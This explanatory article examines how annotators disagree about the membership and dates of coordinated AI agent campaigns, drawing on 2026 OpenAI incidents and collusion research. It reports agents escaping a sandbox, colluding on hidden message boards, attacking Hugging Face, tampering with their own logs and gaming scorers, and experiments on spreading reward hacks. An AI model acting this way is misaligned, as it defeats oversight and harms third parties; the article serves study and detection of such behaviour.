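# Disputed campaign boundaries when labelling coordinated AI agents

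## What a campaign label records, and where annotators part

In the oversight of AI systems, a campaign is a set of agents, actions and times that someone reading the record treats as one coordinated effort. The person or model that assigns this label is the annotator. In a boundary dispute, two annotators agree that some agents worked together but disagree about the extent of the joint effort. One might include four more agents than the other, or date the start three weeks earlier. Developers grade detectors, the systems that read agents' activity and report coordinated groups, against annotators' labels, so the same detector can score well against one annotator's labels and poorly against another's.

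### Agents, actions and logs

An AI agent is a language model set up to pursue a task over many steps, choosing each step itself. A run is one such pursuit, from launch to termination. During a run the agent takes actions, such as executing a command, opening a web page, editing a file or sending a message. The log, also called a transcript or trajectory, lists these actions in order, often with the reasoning the model wrote before each one. *How to Interpret Agent Behavior* (Gao, Sun and colleagues, 2026) sorts the contents of such logs into ten kinds of action, including planning and retrieval, and 46 finer ones, using a scheme that describes one agent at a time.

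Overseers also want labels for groups, partly because a group can do what its members cannot. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), an outside evaluator's study of the attack that OpenAI agents made on the model-sharing platform Hugging Face, describes milestones that the agents probably could not have reached alone. A single log may also show no sign of coordination. *Detecting Multi-Agent Collusion Through Multi-Agent Interpretability* (Rose, Cullen and colleagues, 2026) reports that in one test environment, where collusion arose without any instruction to collude, the agents put their coordination into words in only 2 of 229 collusive episodes. Someone reading those logs one by one would have found almost no evidence of it. During an incident, investigators can also use a group label to identify which other runs to stop or read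 next.

### Whether there was coordination, and how far it went

Boundary disputes are only about the extent of coordination: which agents coordinated, through which actions, and between what times. Whether any of the agents coordinated at all is a separate question, called presence.

The statistical test that Rose and colleagues build compares the hypothesis that no agents collude with the hypothesis that at least one subgroup does. An investigator can reject the first without learning which subgroup is responsible. Among *n* agents there are 2ⁿ − *n* − 1 possible groups of two or more, since the 2ⁿ subsets include *n* with a single agent and one with none. For 20 agents, extent therefore has 1,048,555 possible answers, compared with two for presence, even before anyone considers which actions or hours to include.

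In mid-2026, agents that identified themselves as OpenAI models used a small German-language wiki as an improvised message board. Independent researchers published an account of it, collusion.wiki, that September. Murtuza (2026) writes in *Quantifying Collusion Among Autonomous LLM Agents* that the account convincingly shows that the agents coordinated but does not attempt to measure rigorously how much.

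An overseer can ask in the same request whether coordination is present and how far it extends. *Colosseum* (Nakamura, Kumar and colleagues, 2026), a framework for auditing collusion, gives a language model the private messages of a group of agents and requires it to fill in a fixed form with a true-or-false flag, a list of the agents involved, a short summary, and the numbers of the messages that serve as evidence. The flag records whether coordination is present, and the two lists record part of its extent. The form has no field for when the coordination began or ended. Two auditors could return the same flag with different lists, and anyone comparing only the flags would count them as agreeing.

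### The three parts of extent

A full account of a campaign's extent includes its agents, actions and time span. *MoltGraph* (Mukherjee, Akcora and Kantarcioglu, 2026) records all three for Moltbook, a social network whose members are AI agents. It defines a coordination episode as at least *k* different agents commenting on or upvoting the same item within a window of Δ minutes. It merges overlapping windows and records how many agents took part in each merged episode, what mix of actions they took and how long the episode lasted.

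The number of episodes depends on the rule's two settings, the minimum number of agents and the time window. Applied to the same 30 days of posts, the rule yields 7,485 episodes with a minimum of three agents within five minutes and 2,058 with a minimum of seven within ten. Widening the window from five minutes to ten lowers the count from 7,485 to 5,010 when the minimum is three agents, but raises it from 3,040 to 5,479 when the minimum is five. This is probably because a wider window both catches slower bursts that the narrow window missed and merges neighbouring bursts into one. Neither setting is wrong, but two annotators who applied these different rules would report different campaigns from the same activity.

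Each part of a campaign's extent is also open to dispute on the German wiki, starting with the agents. The archive holds 3,103 user names, but an agent could take a new name at any time. Lütje (2026), in *The Mechanics of a Swarm*, estimates that about 876 separate instances of the test task were behind the activity, and alternative reconstructions range from roughly 800 to 1,400. Annotators may therefore disagree about what counts as one agent even before they consider which agents belong to the campaign.

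Actions are hard to label because participants don't spend all their time on the campaign. The archive shows 2,350 edits in the wiki's busiest hour, of which 1,769 came from one runaway loop that copied four lines onto 293 pages. An annotator who counts everything the agents wrote would include the loop's edits in the campaign, while one who counts only edits that served the coordination would exclude them, and with them three quarters of the hour's edits.

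Labelling rules can change the result as much as judgement does. Murtuza first searched the wiki's revisions for ordinary communication words such as "message" and "reply", and found 33 revisions. After adding the agents' own vocabulary ("relay", "cohort", "confirmed"), the search returned 4,320, or 31.6% of the revisions. In another early version of the same analysis, each revision received only the first label whose rule it met. The broad label "coordination" was checked early and applied to so many revisions that four rarer categories, including probing and exploitation, had none.

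The campaign's dates also depend on what the label covers. Agents were saving text to the wiki by 24 May, and the last archived revision dates from 2 July, so their whole presence on the site spans 39.5 days. Lütje dates their visible coordination from the morning of 16 June to the night of 21 to 22 June, which is less than six days.

Annotators who agree on presence can therefore part in several ways:

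- **One draws a wider circle.** Both start from the same core, and one adds agents or actions at the margin: an agent that read the shared messages and never replied, say, or the runaway loop.
- **One splits what another joins.** The researchers behind collusion.wiki believe that the agents on the wiki were a distinct swarm from the one that attacked Hugging Face. An annotator who gave more weight to the common developer and the common habit of improvising message boards might record one campaign where they record two.
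- **One starts or ends earlier.** The agents may be the same on both lists and the dates different, as with the 39.5 days and the six.

Disputes over which agents belong to a campaign and when it began tend to occur together. An annotator who includes the agents that merely posted links in May also moves the campaign's start date.

Some apparent disputes arise because the annotators worked from different records. Five days after the wiki report came out, Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI’s rogue AI agents reached at least 12 more websites, researchers say*, described further sites where the same group of researchers had found agent activity. An annotator who labelled the incident on 4 September and another who labelled it on 10 September could have applied the same rules and drawn different boundaries. More data would settle that kind of difference, but not a disagreement about whether a silent reader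 belongs to a campaign.

### Twenty agents and two annotators

In an invented example, two annotators read the same logs from twenty agents, numbered 1 to 20. Annotator A puts agents 1 to 6 in a campaign, and Annotator B puts agents 1 to 10 in it. Both say there was exactly one campaign, so they agree completely on presence.

Agents 7 to 10 are disputed, because one annotator puts them in the campaign and another leaves them out. Agents 11 to 20 are uninvolved, because no annotator puts them in any campaign. Perhaps B counted every agent that read a shared plan and A counted only those that acted on it, but agents 7 to 10 are disputed whatever the reason. The example covers only membership, which is the simplest part of extent to count, and leaves out actions and times.

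An evaluator must turn each labelling into a partition before comparing the two with a formula. A partition divides all the items, here the twenty agents, into groups so that each item belongs to exactly one. Items can also be messages or single tool calls. Neither annotator has supplied a partition yet. A has named one group of six and left the other fourteen agents ungrouped, so the evaluator must assign those fourteen to groups.

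There are two common-sense ways to group the agents outside a campaign. The singleton encoding puts each of them in a group of its own, which treats them as unconnected with each other. The single-background encoding puts them all in one group, which treats being outside the campaign as something they share.

| | Annotator A | Annotator B |
|---|---|---|
| Agents in the campaign | 1–6 | 1–10 |
| Agents outside it | 14 | 10 |
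| Groups under the singleton encoding | 15 | 11 |
| Groups under the single-background encoding | 2 | 2 |

The annotators did not choose between these encodings and may never have heard of them. Yet the encoding determines the input to the adjusted Rand index and B-cubed, the standard measures for comparing groupings.

To grade a detector that reads the logs and reports agents 1 to 6 as a coordinated group, the evaluator needs reference labels, which are the labels treated as correct for the test. Many papers call them ground truth, though that term implies more certainty than an annotator can provide. This detector makes no mistakes by A's labels but misses four members of the campaign by B's. A second detector that reports agents 1 to 10 is perfect by B's labels but has four false positives by A's. The agents' behaviour is the same in every case, so which detector scores better depends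 entirely on whether the reference labels include agents 7 to 10 in the campaign.

### What evidence there is

It is hard to say how often real annotators differ in this way, because a literature search in December 2026 found no published dataset that reports agreement on campaign membership among AI agents. The closest is MoltGraph, whose labels come from a rule instead of from people. The rule flags agents that repeatedly appear in bursts of activity around posts that Moltbook has marked as spam. No independent human adjudicators checked the labels, and the researchers warn that the absence of a flag does not verify that an agent was a bystander.

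Experiments can avoid annotators by fixing the membership in advance. In the main benchmark of Rose and colleagues, the colluders are instructed to collude, and Nakamura and colleagues choose at random which two agents share a secret channel. This shows exactly who received the instruction or the channel, but it is a less reliable record of who colluded, since some of the agents in *Colosseum* planned in their messages to collude and then chose actions that did not carry out the plan.

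People labelling agents' logs have mostly judged whether a behaviour was present or answered questions about single exchanges. Three annotators rated 36 transcripts for Nakamura and colleagues on scales from 0 to 5. Their agreement on whether collusion occurred was 0.756 on Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. Agreement fell to 0.513 on a more involved question, whether agents tried or planned to persuade, deceive or manipulate others elsewhere in the system.

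Annotators agreed much less in *Inter-Agent Influence* (2026), for which 247 paid annotators rated 300 transcripts of agents interacting. On the 53 transcripts that two people rated, the two gave the same yes-or-no answer 68% of the time. Kappa, which discounts chance agreement, was only 0.27, implying that about 56% agreement would be expected by chance. When annotators judged whether the findings of the study's scorer were correct, raw agreement rose to 76% but kappa fell to 0.14, because almost all of them said yes to most findings and so would often have agreed by chance.

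Annotators agree more on narrow questions about wording. Lütje had two language models, working separately and from different instructions, code 400 sentences from the wiki for nine features, and kappa ranged from 0.82 to 0.99. Two models may share habits that two people would not, so these figures are not strictly comparable with agreement between people. Still, agreement seems to fall as a label requires more inference about what agents were doing, and deciding which agents belonged to a campaign requires a lot of inference. This is a reason to expect boundary disputes to be common, though the kappa figures don't measure how common they are.

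Direct evidence of how far a campaign extends comes mainly from incident investigations in which several parties described the same events but drew the campaign's boundaries differently. The figures on annotator agreement come from labelled agent logs, though those labels address a related question. Older fields that sort social-media accounts, messages and malware samples into campaigns or families offer methods and longer experience of grouping items whose makers don't want them grouped.

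## The 2026 OpenAI agent incidents and their disputed extent

The best-documented of these investigations concern OpenAI agents that found ways to write to each other in the spring and summer of 2026 and broke into Hugging Face in July. OpenAI, the outside investigators and the commentators all agree that agents coordinated, but they disagree about how many took part, when the effort began, and whether the activity on the German wiki was part of it.

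### Four possible sizes for one attack

The July agents were working on ExploitGym, a benchmark that tests whether a model can exploit a given software vulnerability. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of them and meant to keep each one isolated. Many had tasks with no solution, and some of those agents began looking for ways to cheat. On 8 July one agent left a message in Artifactory, the internal store from which agents install software packages. Others found it and replied, creating what METR calls the main message board.

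Two METR staff members and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI reconstructing what happened. They estimate that about 1,200 agents had used the board by 13 July and that about 700 of them took part in the attack. A model they used for the analysis identified eleven agents as the attack's most important coordinators.

| Group | Agents | What puts an agent in it |
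|---|---|---|
| Launched | tens of thousands | OpenAI started it on an ExploitGym task in July |
| On the main board | about 1,200 | It used the board between 8 and 13 July |
| In the attack | about 700 | A model flagged its log for attacking Hugging Face or for closely related work |
| Chief coordinators | 11 | A model ranked it among the most important coordinators |

Each group contains the next. An annotator labelling the agents that attacked Hugging Face would probably pick the 700. METR traces the attack to a wider effort on the board, where agents wanted to find out how ExploitGym scored them and many hoped that Hugging Face held clues. An annotator who takes that effort as the campaign would treat the attack as one episode in it and could reasonably label all 1,200, including the roughly 500 who never joined the attack. The full set of launched agents is too broad for either purpose,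 because even if "tens of thousands" meant only 20,000, at most 6% of them reached the board.

The choice of group also affects how involved a public model appears to have been in the incident. Some of the agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which the public can use, and the others ran on an unreleased research model that METR calls HPIM, for "highly-persistent internal model". Of the 1,196 logs that OpenAI retrieved by searching for use of the board, 122 came from Sol, or about 10%. METR puts Sol's share of the attackers at about 5%, which is about half its share of the wider group.

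### How METR arrived at 700

Many of the logs run to millions of tokens, the word fragments that models read, so METR had GPT-5.6 Sol do most of the reading. Sol read each log in sections that fit its context window, the amount of text it can take in at once. For each section, it listed the entries that matched a written description, explained its choices and rated each entry's importance from 1 to 5.

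The description used for the attack covered action against Hugging Face's infrastructure and anything "clearly instrumental" to it. METR gives the example of searching online for exposed Hugging Face credentials. Agents began these searches around 9 July, two days before any of them got into Hugging Face's servers, so an agent could count as an attacker without acting directly against that infrastructure. Counting the agents involved also requires a rule for how many flagged entries make an agent a participant, and how important those entries must be.

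Some cases would divide careful human readers too. On the morning of 9 July, agents took over a cloud machine rented by another company's customer because it gave them easier access to the internet for research. Agents later used the same machine as a staging ground for the attack. An annotator who judges by effect would include the agents that took it over in the campaign, while one who judges by purpose would leave them out unless they did something more.

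METR acknowledges that its annotator, Sol, often adopted the point of view of the agent whose log it was reading and made errors that the investigators did not catch for some time. Sol was also one of the two models that had carried out the attack. METR noticed no case of Sol lying in its analysis but was not confident it would have detected one. In a separate sweep for agents that had altered their own logs, Sol missed cases the investigators already knew about, which suggests that such sweeps can undercount. Nobody has published a comparable check on the 700.

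METR also reports that over 90% of agents joined the attack. This percentage has a different denominator from the 58% given by 700 attackers out of 1,200 board users. The higher figure covers only the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack began, based on times that METR had largely reconstructed. Over 90% of 533 is at least 480 agents, so at most about 220 of the 700 attackers can have come from the other 670 or so board users. Many of those users had presumably stopped running before the attack or arrived after it started.

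The 58% figure understates how readily agents joined when they had the chance, because it includes agents that never had one. The higher percentage is also uncertain, because METR warns that some of the 533 agents may have taken part only briefly. A labeller who required sustained work on the attack would count fewer than 700 agents.

A labeller might instead count an agent as part of a campaign only if it had been given a role. METR had analysis agents tag the apparent motives of 100 agents that joined in the busiest hour. They tagged 97 as seeking information about the scorer or access to it, but only 25 as acting on another agent's assignment or as part of a division of labour. METR did not have time to inspect these tags closely. If the tags are right, requiring an assigned role would exclude three quarters of the sample, even though all 100 had read the same board and pursued the same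 target within about an hour of each other.

### What OpenAI placed outside the investigation

OpenAI set the period for METR's investigation at 26 June to 13 July. It said it chose these dates because a model first gained administrator access to Artifactory on 26 June and the last meaningful attack on Hugging Face took place on 13 July. METR's logs support the end date, since they show agents losing access then, and Hugging Face also reports cutting them off that day. METR had no mandate to check whether a model had gained administrator access before 26 June, and nearly all the logs it read date from 7 July or later.

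METR's start date of 26 June excludes earlier message boards that OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) describes. On 12 May an agent in a training run could not reach a file it needed, and left a note in Artifactory asking other agents to upload it. By the next day other agents were finding such notes and adding their own. OpenAI treats these exchanges as activity before the incident. It treats the administrator access of 26 June the same way, although the agents that gained it were also working on ExploitGym. OpenAI's main account of the incident starts on 8 July, twelve days after METR's period begins.

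The end date leaves out agents that went on to compromise OpenAI's own systems between 13 and 19 July, and a later set of agents that rediscovered the main board. These newcomers adopted the earlier agents' practice, begun on 13 July, of signing messages cryptographically to prove who had sent them. METR saw the newcomers' messages in the data but did not pursue them. The newcomers belong to the campaign if using the board and following its customs is enough, but most of them probably do not if members must have worked alongside the others, because so many of the earlier agents had already stopped running.

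METR's terms excluded some questions as well as some dates. METR did not assess whether agents had used the same board to hack targets other than Hugging Face, though OpenAI's report mentions exploitation of one other service. METR also did not cover whether the behaviour was part of a broader pattern of similar incidents, a question that came up with the German wiki nine days after both reports came out.

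OpenAI does not appear to treat a shared target and similar credentials as enough to connect two incidents. On 26 May, agents found six exposed Hugging Face tokens, which work like passwords, and used them to set up a repository and a small web proxy on the platform. Agents attacked the same platform in July, using the same kind of credentials. OpenAI says it has no evidence connecting the May activity to the July incident, and adds that the May activity took place in an unrelated research workload, meaning a separate batch of jobs.

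A difference in workload is weak evidence that two groups of agents were never in touch, although workload is a convenient way to divide them because a developer can look it up in its own records. At the time, many of OpenAI's research workloads shared a single Artifactory login, so agents from different workloads could read the same notes. In the one June log that METR read, an agent remarks that agents with different tasks are using Artifactory to help each other. The May and July agents may still have been unconnected, but their different workloads do not establish that.

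### How the choice of logs changed the picture

METR eventually had 1,196 logs, but on its first visit, at the end of July, it had about 80. OpenAI then added about 200 more. OpenAI had assembled this first set of about 285 by searching for signs of intrusion, such as mentions of Hugging Face's web address or of the vulnerabilities the agents used.

To see how much the set covered, METR drew 100 messages at random from the board and tried to find the agent that wrote each one. Fifteen concerned the attack, and METR found the writers of only three. OpenAI searched more thoroughly and found the writers of six. It then repeated the test with 2,000 random messages, of which about 300 were very clearly about attacking Hugging Face. It traced 25% of those to a log in the set and, because the search misses some matches, estimated the real coverage at roughly 30%.

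The logs that OpenAI had selected for signs of the attack did not include the agents that wrote about 70% of the messages about it. This may be partly because searching for signs of intrusion is more likely to find agents that carried out technical steps than those that planned, relayed messages or asked questions. An annotator using only these logs could have applied a good rule and still missed most of the participants.

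For METR's last visit, in mid-August, OpenAI used a much simpler search. It retrieved the ExploitGym logs from 7 to 13 July that contained the board's address followed by "zz", the letters agents used to begin their messages. This produced the 1,196 logs. METR repeated its test with 100 random messages and identified the writer or likely writer of 99.

The simple search finds only agents that touched the main board, so it would miss an agent that attacked Hugging Face without using the board. The two sets together contain about 1,300 logs, which implies that around 100 of the first 285 did not match the second search. Agents also communicated elsewhere, including on an Artifactory board five hours older than the main one and in datasets on Hugging Face itself. METR judges that these channels carried a small minority of the relevant communication. The search probably missed few attackers,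 but the data cannot rule out that it missed some.

The word "PHASEONE" kept appearing on the board, and METR at first took it for a stage in one of the agents' large projects. Fuller data showed that it was a name, usually that of an agent that organised much of the work. An annotator relying on the first reading would have labelled PHASEONE as a phase of the campaign instead of a leading member.

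How a behaviour is defined can change the number of agents counted, even in the same logs. METR found that at least 20% of the agents in its logs clearly expressed interest in tampering with their own transcripts, and it thinks the classifier applied this criterion narrowly. Earlier estimates were around 50%, but they used laxer criteria and included some other kinds of tampering with the scorer. In 1,300 logs, 20% would be 260 agents and 50% would be 650. The earlier estimates may come from a smaller set of logs, so the definition might not explain the whole difference.

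A similar problem arose in sorting the board's messages by project. An analysis agent drew up 56 categories of work, and another model, GPT-5.6 Terra, assigned each message to one. METR then combined the categories into broader groups based on its own understanding of the agents' goals. It merged messages about tampering with logs and messages about tricking the scorer directly, because the classifier could not reliably tell them apart. This sensibly avoided false precision, but someone who regards the log tampering as a separate campaign can't measure its size from the merged figures.

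### The German wiki

METR and OpenAI published their reports on 26 August, and neither explicitly mentioned the wiki. *Discovery of a new OpenAI agent message board* (Von Arx, Slade Byrd and colleagues, 2026), published at collusion.wiki on 4 September, reported about 18,000 posts by agents. The agents had used more than 3,700 names, compared with 3,103 in the archive that Lütje studied, though there were probably far fewer agents than names.

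These agents had the harmless task of looking up facts on the web under time pressure. The questions usually came in a series of five, and many agents received questions that others had already answered. OpenAI apparently meant the agents to read the web without writing to it, but they found a way to write and used the wiki to share answers and ways around their restrictions.

The extent of the wiki activity is also uncertain. Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026) reports that volunteers soon traced likely agent activity to at least 14 websites, including a wiki for a high school chemistry class. Most of the finds were a handful of posts, and much of the activity had no independent confirmation. The volunteers could read what the agents had written but usually could not tell which company was running them. By then Von Arx and colleagues had added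 ten sites to their account, while OpenAI had acknowledged only the German wiki. An annotator could reasonably count one site or more than ten as part of the campaign.

The larger dispute is whether the wiki and the attack on Hugging Face were parts of one effort. Von Arx and colleagues put both on one timeline but think the two swarms were probably distinct.

According to Fortune (2026), the researchers attribute the further sites to a separate swarm partly because those agents had permission to use the web, whereas the Hugging Face attackers had escaped from a sandbox, an environment meant to isolate them. This shows that the two groups started under different conditions, but not that they had no contact. The agent that left the first request in Artifactory on 12 May belonged to an experiment that also permitted web access, so that permission did not keep agents away from the internal boards.

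Another reason to treat the incidents as separate is that they may have involved different models. The Indian Express' *OpenAI agents hacked a German wiki, posted 18,000 times* (2026) reports the researchers' view that the model behind the wiki agents appears to be distinct from the one that hacked Hugging Face. If so, that supports separating the incidents but doesn't settle the question. The July attack itself combined agents from two models, and nobody has proposed splitting it in two for that reason.

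METR's account of how the July board began is perhaps better evidence that it had a separate origin. The founding agent noticed that it could create folders in Artifactory, realised hours later that other agents could read the folder names, and then wrote its first request for help. It did not know about the board that other agents had started elsewhere in Artifactory five hours before. In the reasoning METR quotes, the agent works out the idea itself and mentions neither a wiki nor an earlier board.

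OpenAI also treats the incidents as separate, but gives less explanation. Outlook Business' *OpenAI Rogue Agents Hacked German Wiki Before Hugging Face Fiasco*, drawing on Reuters, reports OpenAI's position that the German activity was unrelated to the breach and would not have been included in a report on it. In the same response, OpenAI said it could not meaningfully comment on findings it had not seen. A day after the news broke, it confirmed that its agents had been involved and said it had considered the episode misalignment similar to cases it had already shared.

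That reply classifies the wiki incident by type of behaviour, which leaves open whether the agents were connected. OpenAI also had an interest in treating the incident as unrelated, since that would make it easier to justify leaving it out of the August report. OpenAI may well be right, and researchers who had good reason to look for a link share its view. But OpenAI alone holds most of the records that would support the claim.

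Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer who covers AI developments, draws the widest boundary. In *OpenAI and the Wiki Incident* (2026), he treats the incident as a missing part of the Hugging Face story because it explains where the July agents got their "zz" prefix, shows that agents can behave this way on an entirely harmless task, and shows that OpenAI knew about such behaviour while making decisions that preceded the attack.

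Only the prefix suggests a direct link between the two groups of agents, and it is weak evidence because each group had a different practical reason to choose names at the end of the alphabet. On 19 June, a wiki agent noticed that the site's administrator was deleting pages in alphabetical order, and made a backup page whose name began with "ZZZ" so that it would last longer. METR attributes the July prefix to the tool that agents used to read Artifactory, which listed entries in reverse alphabetical order, so names starting with "zz" came first. METR adds that the founding agent may have taken the idea from a repository called "zzhacked" that it happened to see there.

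Mowshowitz's other two points are about how the attack became possible and what OpenAI should have disclosed, and both can be correct even if no wiki agent ever exchanged a message with a July agent. Von Arx regards the swarms as distinct but also doubts that the Hugging Face hack would have happened if OpenAI had disclosed the wiki activity. The two views therefore conflict less than they seem to, because a history of the incident can include the wiki without counting its agents as part of the campaign.

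### What evidence would decide it

The most useful evidence would be signs of contact between the groups, which should not be difficult to look for. The wiki posts are public. OpenAI has the July messages and says it preserved the storage of the Artifactory system it took offline on 5 July, which was running during the wiki's busiest weeks. OpenAI could search those records for the wiki's address, much as it searched for the main board's address to find the 1,196 logs. One match would show that an agent knew of the other group. Regular exchanges of answers or plans would be good grounds for recording a single campaign.

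The agents' chains of thought, the reasoning they produced as they worked, would also help. OpenAI holds these, while Von Arx and colleagues could see only what agents wrote on the wiki. The chains of thought might show whether the wiki agents knew of the Artifactory boards and whether they considered the agents there partners. They might also reveal contact that left no trace in public posts.

Training records could show another kind of connection. OpenAI says its research model had been trained during the period when agents had an unintended message board and internet access through Artifactory. The wiki researchers do not know whether the lookup tasks were training or testing. If the same model was also trained on those tasks, it could have learned to build message boards there and done so again in July, without any agent passing on a message. Several OpenAI researchers told METR that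 the models involved had tended to improvise such boards since at least May.

A shared training history would explain why the two groups behaved alike, but annotators could still disagree about how many campaigns to record. An annotator who requires agents to have acted together would record two campaigns with a common cause, while one who wants labels that help a developer trace a behaviour to its source might record one. If the records showed neither contact nor shared training, little would connect the wiki agents to the attack beyond their developer and their similar response to restrictions.

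## Which agents belong to a campaign

Even a complete record of every message and every line of reasoning would leave a campaign's membership open unless annotators agreed on what makes an agent a member. There are four obvious criteria:

- exchange of messages: the agent sent messages to other participants and received messages from them;
- shared aim: the agent was trying to bring about the same result as the others;
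- causal contribution: the agent's actions made that result more likely, or larger;
- common control: the same person or organisation directed the agent and the others.

An annotator who relies on only one of these criteria will include some agents that don't seem to belong and leave out others that do. Such cases have no established correct answer, so the only way to test a criterion is to ask someone who knows what the agents did whether its results look right.

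### Exchange of messages

Messages are the easiest evidence to collect and are often plentiful. METR counted more than 70,000 messages and files on the main board between 8 and 13 July.

The criterion fails for an agent that only reads. Suppose an agent takes a stolen credential from the board and uses it against Hugging Face without ever posting. An annotator would have to leave it out because it sent no messages, although it did the same thing as attackers that posted. The annotator could count receiving messages as enough, but would then have to include every agent that opened the board, whatever it did next. At least one agent in the July incident worked out that another had probably uploaded malicious datasets to Hugging Face and decided not to get involved. A commenter on *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning*, the copy of METR's report on the forum LessWrong,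 asked for that agent's name so that people could honour it.

The criterion also covers agents that wrote to the others about something other than cheating. Some agents used the board to look for the intended solutions to their tasks. OpenAI had not permitted them to cooperate, but they were not trying to cheat the scorer, so an annotator labelling the effort to cheat would have no good reason to include them.

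It also isn't always clear what counts as a message. Artifactory let users see each other's activity, so agents could see which packages others were installing before any of them had written a message. An agent that finds a useful tool this way has learned from another agent that did not intend to communicate.

### Copying without contact

Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, studied agents that could see each other's work. The 17 preregistered experiments included 20,111 agents, counting an agent again in each round it played. Each agent received a programming problem in which one of the visible tests expected a wrong answer, so a correct program always failed it. The instructions forbade agents to tailor their code to particular tests and told them to stop and explain if they could not complete the task. An agent cheated if it tailored its code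 to pass the faulty test. In the team experiments, agents could open a file showing the code their teammates had submitted in the previous round, usually marked as accepted or rejected.

Of the agents that saw a teammate's accepted cheat, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents, in which each agent saw the latest code of six neighbours but not whether it had been accepted. One planted agent in each network cheated in every round. Agents with at least one cheating neighbour cheated 44% of the time, compared with 2% for the others.

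The planted honest agents posted warnings in half of these conditions and stayed silent in the other half. An annotator who required an exchange of messages would find no campaign in the silent networks, which seems right because the cheaters had agreed on nothing and each could pass its own test without help. Open encouragement made no difference in a separate experiment, where 53 of 84 agents cheated when the cheater recommended its approach in the team chat and 54 of 84 cheated when it didn't.

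An annotator would also struggle to tell which agents had copied. In the experiment where Vaid checked, every cheater had written original code, so a search for identical programs would have found nothing. Many agents would have cheated without seeing an example. With GPT-5.6 Luna, 44% of agents cheated when the record contained no accepted cheat and 96% when it contained one. If seeing a cheat never puts an agent off, about 46% of the cheaters in the second group (44 out of 96) would have cheated anyway. For GPT-4.1 the rates were 9% and 86%, which reduces that share to about one in ten. A log entry showing that a cheater had seen an accepted cheat is therefore much stronger evidence of copying for GPT-4.1 than for GPT-5.6 Luna. Claude Opus 5.5 never copied, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat.

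Vaid also showed lone agents a working cheat as a snippet of code with no author, and the number that cheated rose from 4 of 60 to 12 of 60. Someone tracing how a tactic spreads would want to record that these agents had seen the snippet, but that does not make them members of a campaign, because there was no joint effort for them to join.

### A shared aim

Agents can share an aim without being connected. In Vaid's first team experiment, 133 of 408 agents cheated in the opening round, when the shared record was still empty. They all broke the same rule to pass a faulty test. Vaid traced this to one sentence in their instructions, which said that code passing the visible tests would be accepted. Of 68 lone agents that received the sentence, 30 cheated, compared with 4 of 68 team agents that had an empty record and did not receive it. The 133 cheaters were responding separately to the same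 prompt, so an annotator who went by their aim alone would wrongly label them a campaign.

A stricter version of the criterion requires agents to want the group to succeed, not just themselves. There is sometimes good evidence of this. METR found that some agents on the July board ran experiments because the results would help the others, even though the experiments were likely to spoil their own tasks. This is hard to explain if each agent cared only about its own score. But the stricter version would exclude an agent that worked alongside the others for days only to improve its own score, and many people would call that agent a member.

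Either version excludes an agent that helps unknowingly. If a coordinator asks an agent to look up some public documentation without saying why, the agent might supply something essential to the attack while aiming only to answer the question. Chains of delegation make this more likely. In METR's random sample of 30 agents, 9 had received assignments that originated with a single coordinator, and agents often split up their work and passed parts of it on. The sample is small, so the true share could be anywhere from about 17% to 48%. METR does not say how many of these agents knew what their assignments were for.

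Annotators must also infer an agent's aim, usually from its written reasoning. Vaid's agents often wrote that they were cheating because the record showed a cheat had been accepted. Vaid treats this as weaker evidence than the experiments that changed only the label on the cheat, because written reasoning can leave out what caused a decision. An annotator studying a past incident has the written reasoning but cannot rerun the incident with a different label on the cheat.

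### Causal contribution

An annotator who asks which agents made a difference will include the unknowing helper. Including it is useful for stopping an attack, since removing the helper may stop the attack whatever the helper believed.

Innocent agents can also make others more likely to cheat. In one of Vaid's experiments, 14% of agents cheated after seeing the work of six honest teammates whose correct code had failed the faulty test, compared with none of those that saw an empty record. The six teammates had followed every instruction, but a purely causal criterion would put them in the group of cheaters.

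The test can also leave out agents that plainly took part, because large groups duplicate a lot of effort. With GPT-5.6 Luna, one accepted cheat raised the rate of cheating to 96%, and three raised it to 100%. The result would have been much the same without any one of the three, so the test excludes them all. It would probably exclude most of the roughly 700 agents that attacked Hugging Face for the same reason. The main coordinator in July complained in its reasoning of "too many duplicate efforts".

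A better test is whether the agent belonged to some set of agents whose combined actions would have been enough to produce the outcome, but not without that agent. Each of the three cheaters passes, since any one of them could have produced most of the rise alone. The test still requires knowing what would have happened in other circumstances. Vaid could measure that by running thousands of agents, but an investigator has only one incident to work from.

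### When an ordinary user amplifies a campaign

Causal contribution is also the main reason to count people or agents as part of a campaign when they spread its message without belonging to its organisation. In *Emergent Coordinated Behaviors in Networked LLM Agents*, Orlando, Ye and colleagues (2026) simulated such a campaign on a small social network modelled on X. They instructed 10 of the 50 agents, the operators, to promote a political candidate and spread a hashtag that only they knew at the start. The other 40 played ordinary users, half sympathetic to the campaign's politics and half opposed.

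In the simplest version, the operators shared a goal but did not know who the other operators were. Even so, 83% of their re-shares were of other operators' posts. Random re-sharing would have given about 18% if all agents had posted equally often, because only 9 of the 49 other agents were operators. The figure rose to 96% when the operators were told who their teammates were, and was 95% when they could also discuss strategy privately. A shared goal was therefore enough to produce most of the pattern that a detector would look for.

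The hashtag soon spread to the ordinary users. According to the preprint of the same study (Orlando, Saeedi and colleagues, 2025), over 80% of the sympathetic users adopted it after seeing just 10 of the operators' posts. An annotator who counted everyone who used the hashtag as part of the campaign would add at least 16 agents to the original 10, more than doubling its size.

An ordinary user who repeats a slogan is probably not a member. It contributes to the result and may have exchanged messages with operators, but it takes no instructions from them and may not know their plan. According to the preprint, using the hashtag also need not mean endorsing the operators' objectives. Someone measuring the campaign's reach should count these users as its audience. A user's status would change if it learned of the plan and agreed to help, but the simulation's reference labels could not record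 this because they depend on the prompt each agent received at the start.

These results come from one model, Llama 3.3 70B, on a network with no moderators, where a fifth of the agents were operators. They are better evidence of how the groups differed than of how far a real campaign would spread.

### Common control

Common control works best as a criterion where the participants have no reason to talk to each other. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) describes three campaigns to copy the abilities of its Claude models by training other models on their answers, a technique called distillation. Anthropic attributes the campaigns to the Chinese AI companies DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, which it says used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to generate over 16 million exchanges. Here the annotator would label accounts instead of agents, but the problem is similar.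 Accounts that one company directs don't need to write to each other, so an annotator looking for messages between them might find none.

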